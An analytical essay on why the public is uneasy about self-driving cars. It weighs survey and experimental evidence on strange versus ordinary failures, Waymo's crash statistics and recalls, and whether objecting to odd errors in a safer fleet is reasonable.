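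Anthis and colleagues suggest an explanation that would also help with cars. They distinguish between whether a tool fails where people expected it to and whether people can learn where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a human, but people know what it can do, so the difference doesn't bother them. The tool's failures on the simplest diagrams were surprising, but participants could easily spot the pattern and take it into account.

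People would find it much harder to learn where a self-driving car fails, because the failures are rare and depend on details that bystanders can't see. A resident of Phoenix might watch robotaxis every day for a year without seeing a crash, then read that one of the cars had driven into a flooded road. She would learn that the cars can fail in this way, but not how deep the water has to be or whether the next update will fix it. Strange failures may therefore bother people more on the road than they did in this experiment, though nobody has shown this.

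People's impressions of a car can change even when its driving doesn't. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), participants judged a self-driving car that explained its actions. Some explanations gave a wrong reason, and others also misdescribed what the car was doing. Both kinds of error made people less comfortable relying on the car, the second more so. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which covers the same work, adds that the errors lowered participants' opinion of the car's driving ability, although it drove the same way each time. Perhaps this was reasonable, since a car that misdescribes what it is doing may also have detected its surroundings incorrectly.

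### Why blame doesn't settle the question

Blame is about who people think is at fault for a crash, while Kaplan's claim is about whether they will accept the cars. Someone can blame a self-driving car for a crash and still be willing to use one. In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, how much people blamed the computer had almost no relation to how willing they had been beforehand to use a self-driving car. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted self-driving cars more tended to blame them more, perhaps because they had expected better.

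The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to whether a car's failure at it is predictable. A car that always brakes too late for cyclists at one kind of junction fails at an easy task, but cyclists can learn to avoid it there. Failures that happen only in very difficult situations may be impossible to foresee. The studies of blame mostly show that people dislike mistakes on easy tasks, which they would do even if they didn't care whether the mistakes were predictable.

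The largest gap is that the driving experiments never vary how often the cars crash. Each participant reads about one incident at a time, and the 2023 and 2026 experiments give every driver a perfect record. These experiments can show that one crash seems worse than another, but not how many ordinary crashes people would accept to avoid one strange one.

*Choice experiments* are designed to measure this kind of tradeoff. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the choices how much each difference matters. *Death by automation* (2020) used this method and found that people give more weight to a death caused by a self-driving car than to one caused by an ordinary car, but the difference was considerably smaller than earlier work had suggested. In one of those earlier studies, by Overakker (2017), a death caused by a software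 bug counted about four times as much as a death caused by an ordinary car, and a death caused by hackers counted 5.5 times as much.

The difference between 4 and 5.5 comes closest to measuring Kaplan's effect in driving, because a machine caused the death in both cases and only the reason differed. But hacking involves a criminal, so it may frighten people for reasons unrelated to strange errors. Neither study compared an ordinary driving mistake with a strange one.

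### The experiment that would test Kaplan's claim

No published experiment seems to hold the crash rate of self-driving cars fixed while varying how they fail. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could choose between two fleets for their city, each described by its number of crashes and a typical cause. The injuries and victims would have to be the same in both, since Müller's results show how easily danger outweighs everything else.

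The causes should separate the two ideas in Kaplan's phrase. These invented examples show how:

| | People could learn when it happens | People could not learn when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A human might do it | Misjudges bends in heavy rain | Occasionally overlooks a motorcycle when changing lanes |
| A human would not do it | Brakes hard for steam from manholes | Swerves because of rare patterns of light on its lens |

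People want human-like mistakes if they avoid the fleets in the bottom row, and mistakes they can anticipate if they avoid those in the right-hand column. A carmaker could make its cars' mistakes somewhat easier to anticipate by telling the public about their known weaknesses, but this would do little to make the mistakes more human-like.

The experiment should also vary the number of crashes, to find out how much people care about the kind. Let *k* be the number of ordinary crashes that people consider as bad as one strange crash. A fleet with *N* ordinary crashes and *S* strange ones, per million miles, would then seem as bad as a fleet with

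*N* + *kS*

ordinary crashes. If *k* is 1, only the number of crashes matters. Kaplan's weak claim is that *k* is greater than 1. His strong claim is that *k* is so large that no realistic improvement in safety would make up for strange failures.

Based on the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated, human drivers crashed about 3.2 times as often as Waymo's cars. If every Waymo crash were strange, a *k* of 3.2 would be enough to make Waymo's cars seem no better than human drivers. But a crash in which someone hits a Waymo from behind at a red light isn't strange. If one in ten Waymo crashes were strange, which is only a guess, *k* would have to be about 23.

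A weight of 23 is far greater than anything in the experiments described here, although none of them measured *k* directly. News coverage could have a similar effect without so large a weight. If reporters ignored most ordinary crashes and covered every strange one, people might think strange crashes were much more common than they are. The experiment could test this by giving some participants the crash rates, some a news story about one crash, and some both.

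Participants should also say whether they would ride in the cars, cross the road in front of them and allow them in their city, since their answers may differ. Some of the fleets should have human drivers, because without that comparison a general dislike of machines could look like a dislike of strange mistakes. According to earlier work summarised in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), people tend to want a machine to be considerably safer than a human before they accept it.

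## What else could explain public discomfort?

Kaplan's claim about strange failures is only one explanation for why people are uneasy about self-driving cars. They may dislike having no control over the car, or distrust the company that runs it. Many may think the cars crash more often than human drivers. Surveys can help distinguish between these explanations because each implies something different about who would be uneasy and what would reassure them. However, hardly any surveys include questions about kinds of failure.

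### How uneasy people are

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (2026) surveyed Americans early in the year, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) followed in May. YouGov (2026) also asked British adults a similar question. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026), people who live where Waymo already operates rated its safety.

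| Who answered, in 2026 | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,119 American adults, February | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| 8,567 American adults, February and March | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |
| 1,112 American adult citizens, May | How safe they would feel as a passenger in one | 61% somewhat or very unsafe |
| 5,168 British adults, January | Willingness to be a passenger, if British roads allowed the cars | 68% unwilling |
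| 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, February to May | Safety of robotaxis from accidents or injuries | 9% safe or very safe |

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found that Britons were the most uneasy, at 73%. YouGov also asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, and 85% chose the human driver.

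### People who have ridden in one

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. But Pew surveyed only about 250 riders, and riders are not typical Americans. Batur and Pendyala found that men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and that people aged 25 to 44 were over ten times as likely as those over 64. People who already liked the idea of driverless cars were presumably also more likely to ride in one early on.

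It isn't clear how many people have ridden in a self-driving car. Pew's figure was 5%, and Batur and Pendyala's was 7%. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports a figure of 10% from a Gallup poll a few months earlier. Some of those people may have counted rides in driver-assistance cars, since Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision.

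A better test is to question the same people before and after a ride. Peng Liu, a researcher at Tianjin University, and his colleagues did this with 300 passengers in a partly automated car. The passengers' trust rose and their negative feelings weakened, according to *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis. A ride probably reassures people, although the presence of a human who could take over may have reassured some of these passengers. Even if riding accounted for the whole difference in the Pew survey, and every American took a ride, 60% would still be less than very comfortable.

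### Do people think the cars crash more?

Kaplan had in mind people who accept that self-driving cars are safer but still object to the way they fail. There aren't many such people yet. In YouGov's May survey, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. 34% expected more deaths and injuries on the roads if self-driving cars became widespread, and 21% expected fewer.

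If this belief is the main cause of the unease, convincing evidence of a low crash rate should reassure people, even if the cars fail in strange ways. But the belief may come partly from news of strange failures.

The crash rate might have to be very low. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used a survey of 499 people in China to estimate how low. Participants rated how acceptable they found different levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group rated the risks of human driving and the other rated the risks of self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept.

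They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means preventing 75% to 80% of road deaths. Liu, Wang and Vincent got a similar result in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. For crashes that only damage property, the cars had to be about 3.5 times as safe in both countries. Waymo's crash rate is a little under a third of the human rate, so it would not quite meet that standard even if nobody cared how its cars failed.

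These numbers are not reliable enough to use as a legal standard. The samples weren't representative, none of the participants had ridden in a self-driving car, and most people find it hard to compare one death in 100,000 with one in a million. People also already live with much more risk than they say they accept. Half of the South Korean participants would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the level that half of the participants would accept.

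Societies also tolerate different death rates from different kinds of transport. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff reported in 2006 that, by one estimate, British train operators were willing to spend tens of millions of pounds for each life saved. Spending per life saved is much lower for cars, although cars are far more dangerous and there are cheap ways to make them safer.

Americans don't seem to think of trains as especially dangerous or especially safe. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), 75% called driving a car safe and 57% said the same of trains, subways and light rail, but a quarter had no opinion about trains. Among people with an opinion, 76% called each safe. A stricter standard for railways therefore needn't come from a belief that they kill more people. One likely reason is that a single organisation runs the train and passengers can do nothing about its safety. The same is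 true of a robotaxi, so people may be judging it by the standard they use for trains, regardless of how it fails.

### Loss of control

Batur and Pendyala found that 74% of Americans want to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong. If loss of control explains the unease, we should expect a steering wheel and a brake pedal to reassure people even if the car's mistakes remain strange. We should also expect people to worry much more about riding in these cars than about walking near them.

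YouGov's May survey allows a rough test, because it asked how safe people would feel with and without driverless cars.

| Situation | Feel unsafe with driverless cars | Feel unsafe without them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% |
| Driver in a city | 58% | 21% |
| Pedestrian in a city | 62% | 26% |

The difference between driverless and ordinary cars was largest for passengers, at 49 percentage points, but it was still 36 points for pedestrians. Pedestrians have no control over an approaching car, whether or not it has a driver. Passengers in ordinary cars have little control either, yet hardly any feel unsafe. So most of the unease must come from something other than losing control of the car.

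Trains support the same point, since passengers never control them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways between 2019 and 2025 but less comfortable with robotaxis. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most people in London would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a staff member on board. People may not need to be in control themselves as long as some human is. Trains also run on rails and can do little that would surprise people, so public acceptance of them fits Kaplan's view as well.

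### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Two groups of qualities stood out, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity for risks that are new and hard to observe. Expected deaths alone did not explain how risky people thought a hazard was.

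Self-driving cars are new, and most people find it hard to see how the cars make decisions. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the unease should fade as the cars become ordinary, even if they keep making strange mistakes.

Liu, Wang and Vincent measured fear and dread separately from trust. They asked 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea to imagine a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Some imagined a taxi with a human driver and others a self-driving one. In South Korea, students rated their fear and dread at an average of 3.5 out of 10 for the human-driven taxi and 6.4 for the self-driving one. Students also trusted the self-driving taxi less and were less willing to ride in it. Fear accounted for more of the difference in willingness than trust did, but lower trust, not fear, explained why students found the risks of the self-driving taxi less acceptable.

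The researchers then told 120 other South Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. This group's trust and willingness to ride were close to those for the human-driven taxi, but their fear was still much higher, at 5.4. This suggests that much of the fear doesn't come from the crash rate, and that people will ride anyway if the car is safe enough. But we don't know what they were afraid of. A student who imagined the car suddenly swerving for no reason would have scored high for dread, and Kaplan would count her as evidence for his view.

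### Thinking one drives better than average

Most people think they drive much better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver would not seem like an improvement to them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 896 Americans how safely they drove compared with everyone else, and half put themselves at or above the 76th percentile. The more highly people rated their own driving, the safer they wanted a self-driving car to be.

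If this belief causes the unease, correcting it should make people demand less safety from self-driving cars. People should also demand as much safety from a human taxi driver as from a self-driving car. Shariff and colleagues tested both predictions on 1,925 people recruited online. They told about half of them that most people overestimate their own abilities, including at driving. Those people then rated themselves 12 percentile points lower on average and became less demanding of human drivers, but they wanted self-driving cars to be about as safe as before. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

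Overconfidence therefore probably explains little of the unease about these cars in particular. YouGov's May survey also suggests this, since 72% of respondents thought their own driving was safer than a driverless car, only seven points more than the 65% who thought the average person's driving was safer. Overconfidence also can't explain why pedestrians are uneasy.

### News coverage

People might also be uneasy because of the lopsided news coverage that Musk complained about. Shariff and colleagues note that about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and that the death in Tempe got far more attention than any of the others. If coverage explains the discomfort, people should be frightened whether or not the crash was strange, and the fear should fade once reporters move on.

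AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures below come from Fortune (2017), Shariff and colleagues, Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
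|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| October 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after the Tempe crash |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% | A year after it |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Before the Cruise crash |
| 2025 | About 60% | Over a year after the Cruise crash |

Researchers often attribute the rise in fear from 63% to 73% to the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in the same month. They may well be right, but fear had fallen 15 points during 2017 for no obvious reason, so a 10-point change is not unusual in this series. Fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, before the Cruise crash. The share of drivers who told AAA they would trust a self-driving car was 9% both in 2023 and in early 2024, a few months after that crash.

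The events of last winter also had no obvious lasting effect. In YouGov's September poll, *Driverless Cars* (2025), 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. By May 2026, after the San Francisco power cut and the Santa Monica crash, 32% were. Polls this far apart can miss a scare that lasts a few weeks, and coverage may keep people steadily uneasy without causing jumps. We also can't use these polls to separate the effect of the amount of coverage from that of the strangeness of the crash, because strange crashes get more coverage.

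### Companies and who answers for a crash

People may object more to the companies behind self-driving cars than to the cars themselves. In YouGov's May survey, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Texans polled in June 2026 supported the idea of the cars but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). If distrust of companies is the main problem, people should be less uneasy about the same car, with the same failures, when an organisation they trust runs it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

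The limited evidence suggests that public opinion of a company and willingness to use its cars can change in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse during the year while more of them considered using it.

People may also feel angry and betrayed when a product advertised as safe hurts someone. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on what they called betrayal aversion. People awarded more damages to the victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had started it than when a refrigerator had. Some participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted worse protection overall to avoid a small risk of one kind of harm, much as Kaplan expects people to do with cars. But a failure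 doesn't have to be strange to feel like a betrayal. People could feel betrayed if a self-driving car sold as safer than a human made an ordinary mistake, such as running a red light.

In YouGov's May survey, 40% of Americans picked confusion about liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, compared with 59% each for technical malfunctions and job losses for drivers, and 53% for difficulty with unexpected situations. Liability therefore doesn't seem to be the main concern, and the survey gives little reason to expect that a law making companies pay for every crash their software caused would reassure people a good deal, though such a law may still be a good idea. The answer about unexpected situations is closer to Kaplan's concern, but respondents chose from a list, and a car can fail in an ordinary way when something unexpected happens.

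Some people's objections have nothing to do with safety. *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people in which 42% said they would refuse to use robotaxis even if they were completely safe, and another 22% ruled them out entirely. Strange crashes wouldn't be a reason to refuse a completely safe car. Some respondents probably didn't believe the premise, but others may have been thinking of jobs. HealthDay (2026) reports that most Americans in a late-2021 survey expected people to lose their jobs because of driverless cars.

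### Does opinion follow exposure?

People who live in areas with robotaxis are more positive about them. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 Americans, in which 52% of those in areas where Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. About 30% of parents in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

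These figures compare different cities at one time, and Waymo didn't choose its cities at random. It started in places such as San Francisco and Austin, which have many young graduates. Batur and Pendyala found that education predicted comfort with the cars better than anything else they measured. The right comparison would follow residents of one city from before the service began until well after, but no such survey seems to exist.

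After more than a year of robotaxi service in Los Angeles, only 9% of residents in the LABarometer survey considered robotaxis safe from accidents. But only 12% considered Uber and Lyft safe, and the difference could be due to chance. In the national YouGov survey, by contrast, people chose the human driver over the driverless car by nine to one. The questions were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that people in Los Angeles may see less difference between human drivers and driverless cars than other Americans do.

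National opinion has hardly improved as the cars have spread. The Gallup poll found that 19% of Americans thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, down from 28% in 2018. JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in 2026. Most Americans still live far from any robotaxi, so they have become more familiar with the cars only through the news.

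### Which explanations fit best?

Unfamiliarity fits this pattern best. It can explain why riders are more comfortable than non-riders, why people in Waymo's cities are more positive than others, and why the rest of the country has barely changed its mind. A mistaken belief about the crash rate fits nearly as well, since someone who has taken fifty uneventful rides has good reason to think crashes are rare. Loss of control can explain only a small part of the pattern, because pedestrians are uneasy too. The same is true of overconfidence, because people stay demanding after they learn to doubt their own driving.

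The surveys can't separate unfamiliarity from Kaplan's explanation. A failure seems strange partly because people don't know the machine, and it may seem ordinary once they do. Drivers don't find it strange when a car skids on ice, but someone who had only travelled by horse might.

Regular riders could help to show whether unfamiliarity with the cars explains the discomfort, because they know the cars well and mostly trust them. If they still objected much more to a strange crash than to an ordinary one that did the same harm, unfamiliarity would probably not be the reason.

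## Is it reasonable to object to strange failures in a safer car?

If people mind strange crashes more than ordinary ones, as Kaplan claimed, they may be making a mistake. Suppose a city can choose between human drivers who kill 100 people a year in familiar ways and self-driving cars that kill 50 a year in odd ways. If it chooses the human drivers, 50 more people die every year, and they are no better off because their crashes are easier to understand.

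Jonathan Adkins runs GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, he complained that people expect self-driving cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wants people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported.

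His argument works only if the cars really do cause less harm in total, and if nothing matters except the total.

### How strong are the totals?

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They counted only 64 Waymo crashes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

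Waymo has published newer figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
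|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag going off | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but other researchers can check them because the crash data come from federal reports and Waymo publishes its data. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

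How much safer the cars appear depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and raises it because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but someone who distrusts them can still cite the much smaller IIHS figure.

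Neither comparison includes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reports that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. That can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. According to an older version of Waymo's page, the human rates also don't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

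There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets. This evidence doesn't apply to other companies, which don't publish their mileage.

### Deaths are too rare to settle the matter

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a difference to be statistically significant. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To see how many miles a fleet would need, suppose it is exactly as dangerous as that, so that its risk of a death in any one mile is *r* = 1.2/100,000,000. Its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is

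(1 − *r*)^*m* ≈ *e*^(−*rm*).

We want *m* to be large enough that a fleet this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting *e*^(−*rm*) equal to 0.05 gives *rm* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

*m* = 3/*r* = 250 million miles.

A fleet that drives 250 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of avoiding any. After one death, a fleet needs about 395 million miles to show the same thing, and after two, about 525 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including the one in Dallas, and the national rate may not be the right comparison for city streets.

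Some people think this sets the bar far too high. In 2018, GM said its self-driving test cars were at fault in none of their 22 crashes in California over the past year. John Q (2018), in *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots*, argued that if the cars were as likely to be at fault as the humans, the chance of this would be about one in 4 million, the same as tossing 22 heads in a row. One reader replied that the police usually assign fault by looking at the last second or two before a crash, so a car that drives disruptively can cause many crashes without ever being found at fault.

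John Q was right that we can learn a lot from common events before we have data on rare ones. But those test cars came from Cruise, and a clean record in ordinary collisions did not indicate that one of the company's robotaxis would drag a woman along a San Francisco street five years later.

Serious injuries are probably the best substitute measure for deaths, and Waymo's advantage there is very large. If its crashes kill about as many people for each serious injury as human crashes do, its death rate must also be low. That is a fair assumption for ordinary crashes, but not for strange ones. A car that drives into a freeway construction zone at high speed might kill several workers at once, even if none of its earlier crashes had hurt anyone badly.

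Simulation has a similar gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the fatal mistakes people make. But the test used only crashes between human drivers, so it could not include a mistake that only a computer would make.

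### What one strange error can reveal

An ordinary crash tells us little about whether a car's software has a serious hidden fault, because such crashes happen to good drivers too. A strange error can tell us much more. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a new release contains a serious fault. A robotaxi then gets hit from behind in traffic, which had a 50% chance of happening that month if the fault existed and a 40% chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault becomes

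(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.012,

so it has hardly changed. Now suppose that a car instead stops for a school bus and then drives past the children getting off. If that had a 50% chance of happening with the fault and a 0.1% chance without it, the probability of a fault jumps to 83%. Nobody needs to be hurt for the engineers to learn this, and an event that hurts nobody doesn't appear in the crash rate.

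In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side, passing close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA. The agency opened an investigation in October based on only this event, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus* reports that the agency thought similar incidents were very likely. The agency was right, as Waymo later linked the same fault to 12 traffic citations from a period of about seven weeks.

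The problem would have taken much longer to show up in crash totals. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at that rate. Human drivers would average about 0.2 deaths over that distance. Even if the fault had made the cars three times as deadly as human drivers, there would have been a 52% chance of no deaths before Waymo fixed it.

It is reasonable to worry about a strange error in a fleet with a good record, at least until someone has explained it. The worry should fade if the cause turns out to be harmless, or if the cars then meet the same situation thousands of times without repeating the error.

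### One fault in every car

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo also designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past to get out of the way.

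No parent watching from the pavement could have guessed this reason. All 3,067 cars had the fault, because they all had the software.

Waymo began sending out a fix on 5 November and had updated every car by 17 November. It announced a recall in December, although no car had hit anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

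But Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier repair worked, covering 2,895 cars (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

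The incident rate could have fallen a long way after the repair, even though a majority of the incidents came later. The period before the repair lasted about two months, while the period after it lasted almost a year and had more cars on the road. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so the public can't work out the rate.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It queried a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on, the agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Many human drivers evidently fail at this task too, and nobody can correct them all with one update.

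Freeway construction zones have been a harder problem. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Human drivers also drive into construction zones by accident, but seven of them would probably not make the same mistake on the same day unless they were following one another.

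In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It had already taken its cars off the freeways, and it returned them on 25 June after an update. Between 1 October and 9 November, it recorded another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars and is still working on the remedy.

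Being able to change every car at once is an advantage. Following a collision, Waymo recalled the fleet in the same month over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. It had finished updating the cars before it filed the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). It could also take the whole fleet off the freeways within days, while no government could do that with every driver who is tired or looking at a phone. But the closed lanes show that a company can announce a repair, put its cars back on the road and still have the problem a few months later.

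Updates also weaken the statistics. The 250-million-mile calculation assumes that the fleet's risk stays the same, but at its early 2026 pace Waymo would need well over a year to drive that far, and it would replace the software many times in that period. The school-bus fault was introduced after Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles, so those miles could not have ruled it out. A good record across many releases is evidence that the company tests its software well and that the next release will probably be good too, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of miles on a single release.

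Over many years and many releases, the crash rate includes the effects of shared faults. But a low crash rate gives little protection against a rare fault that hasn't appeared yet, which could affect thousands of cars before anyone noticed. That risk is a good reason to test each release on a small part of the fleet first and to report strange errors even when nobody is hurt, but not to go back to human drivers, who cause far more injuries on city streets.

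### Who is harmed?

Who gets hurt can also change even as the total falls. If self-driving cars cut deaths in a city from 100 a year to 50, 20 of those 50 could be people who would have been safe among human drivers.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| People whom human drivers would have killed | 100 | 30 |
| People who would have been safe | 0 | 20 |
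| Total | 100 | 50 |

The cars save 70 people and kill 20 others. Whether the 20 have been treated unfairly depends on whether anyone could have predicted who they would be. If they are random residents of the city, everybody's risk of dying has halved. The 20 were unlucky, but a year earlier each of them would have had good reason to vote for the cars. Nearly every safety measure has some victims like this. Early airbags, for example, killed some children who would otherwise have lived.

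Suppose that all 20 are road workers, that the city has 10,000 of them, and that human drivers never killed any. Their risk of being killed has risen from zero to 1 in 500 a year. If the other million residents suffered all the deaths under human driving, their risk has fallen from 10 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The total number of deaths is the same as in the earlier example, but the road workers have good reason to object because they face more risk while everyone else is safer.

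Koopman has long argued against relying on averages for this reason. He thinks a self-driving car must be safer than the average human driver, must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups such as pedestrians, and must not drive negligently in particular cases, whatever its overall record. A driver can't excuse running a red light by pointing to twenty years of safe driving, and in his view a company shouldn't be able to use its crash rate to excuse a car that drives past a stopped school bus.

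However, Waymo's cars don't seem to be shifting risk in this way. Injuries have fallen by 93% in crashes with pedestrians and 86% in crashes with cyclists, slightly more than for injury crashes as a whole. The cyclist figure also suggests that the slightly higher rate Teoh and colleagues found earlier, based on three crashes, was bad luck. And if the cars save many lives, delaying them until no group is worse off in any respect would kill people in the meantime.

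The reply works for the groups that Waymo counts. It doesn't yet work for freeway road workers, because the figures cover only surface streets, and the recalls suggest that these workers are among the people most likely to be worse off. The figures also don't separate children getting off school buses from other pedestrians. It is therefore reasonable for Koopman to demand better data, and a quick repair when a particular group is in danger, but it would be much less reasonable to veto any fleet that ever harms someone a human driver would have spared.

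His point about negligence is partly about responsibility, which can't be determined from a crash rate. A company that runs the safest cars in the city can still owe compensation, and even a fine, for a crash. Courts and regulators can punish the error without concluding that the cars should be taken off the road.

### Can people protect themselves?

People can often guard against mistakes they can foresee. A cyclist keeps her distance from parked cars because someone may open a door, and a pedestrian waits when she sees a driver looking at a phone. But she can't do much about a car that swerves because of a pattern of light on its lens. For this reason, someone might conclude that a strange failure is worse than a familiar one even when both happen equally often.

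The crash rate already reflects how hard it is to dodge a self-driving car's strange errors. If pedestrians could dodge half of human drivers' mistakes but none of the computers', the crashes they avoided would lower only the human total. A fleet that still has fewer crashes is therefore safer even after people have done their best to avoid both kinds of driver, and treating the difficulty of dodging its errors as a further mark against it would count that difficulty twice.

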